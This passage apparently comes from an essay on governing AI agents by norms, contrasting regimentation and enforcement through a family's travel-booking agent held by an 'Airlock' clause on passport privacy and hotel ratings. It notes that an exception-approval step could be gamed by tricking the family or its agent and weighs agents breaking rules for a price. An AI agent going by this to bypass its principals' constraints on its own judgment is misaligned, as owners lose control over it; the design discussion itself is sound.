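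*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is sanction"; Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) compares three ways to run a chess match. In a computer game, a player can't move a rook diagonally. With a flawless automatic referee, a player can make that illegal move but is certain to be penalized, so will make it only if it is worth more than the penalty. The Peraire-Bueno brothers faced much the same choice on Ethereum. A human referee misses some illegal moves and may need a committee to supervise them. The committee could fail too, so supervision has to end with rules that nobody can break or whose violations nobody punishes.

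Regimentation shortens this chain, but it can slow ordinary business. A postal service could prevent anyone from receiving damaged goods by having the courier wait while each customer opens the parcel and confirms its condition. Grossi and colleagues point out that deliveries would then be much slower and customers would always have to be home. Many rules can't be regimented at all. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) states that preventing every forbidden action is often difficult or impossible, which is why researchers developed enforcement.

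Sometimes breaking a rule is right. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of exceeding the speed limit in an emergency. Suppose the family arrives at midnight to find its hotel closed, and the only free room nearby is in a hotel rated 6. A human travel agent would book it and explain later, but the Airlock would block the booking. The family could reserve the right to approve exceptions, but then anyone who tricked the family, or its own AI agent, into approving one could get around the clause.

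Preventing violations also removes a way for an agent to earn trust. Grossi and colleagues note that a chess player who could cheat unnoticed but doesn't may gain credit with the opponent. A travel agent that has arranged a thousand trips inside the Airlock has shown that it can do the work, but not that it would keep a passport private if it were able to share it.

Grossi and colleagues expect most designers to regiment a small number of rules and enforce the rest. For the family, the passport clause is a good candidate for prevention, because nobody can take back a copy once it has gone to the wrong person, and the agency may be unable to pay for the harm. The hotel clause could instead let the agency book a hotel rated below 7 if it gave up 100 euros of its fee. The agency would have no reason to do that for a 40-euro commission, but it would do so at midnight if the alternative was to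 leave the family without a room and lose the whole 300-euro fee.
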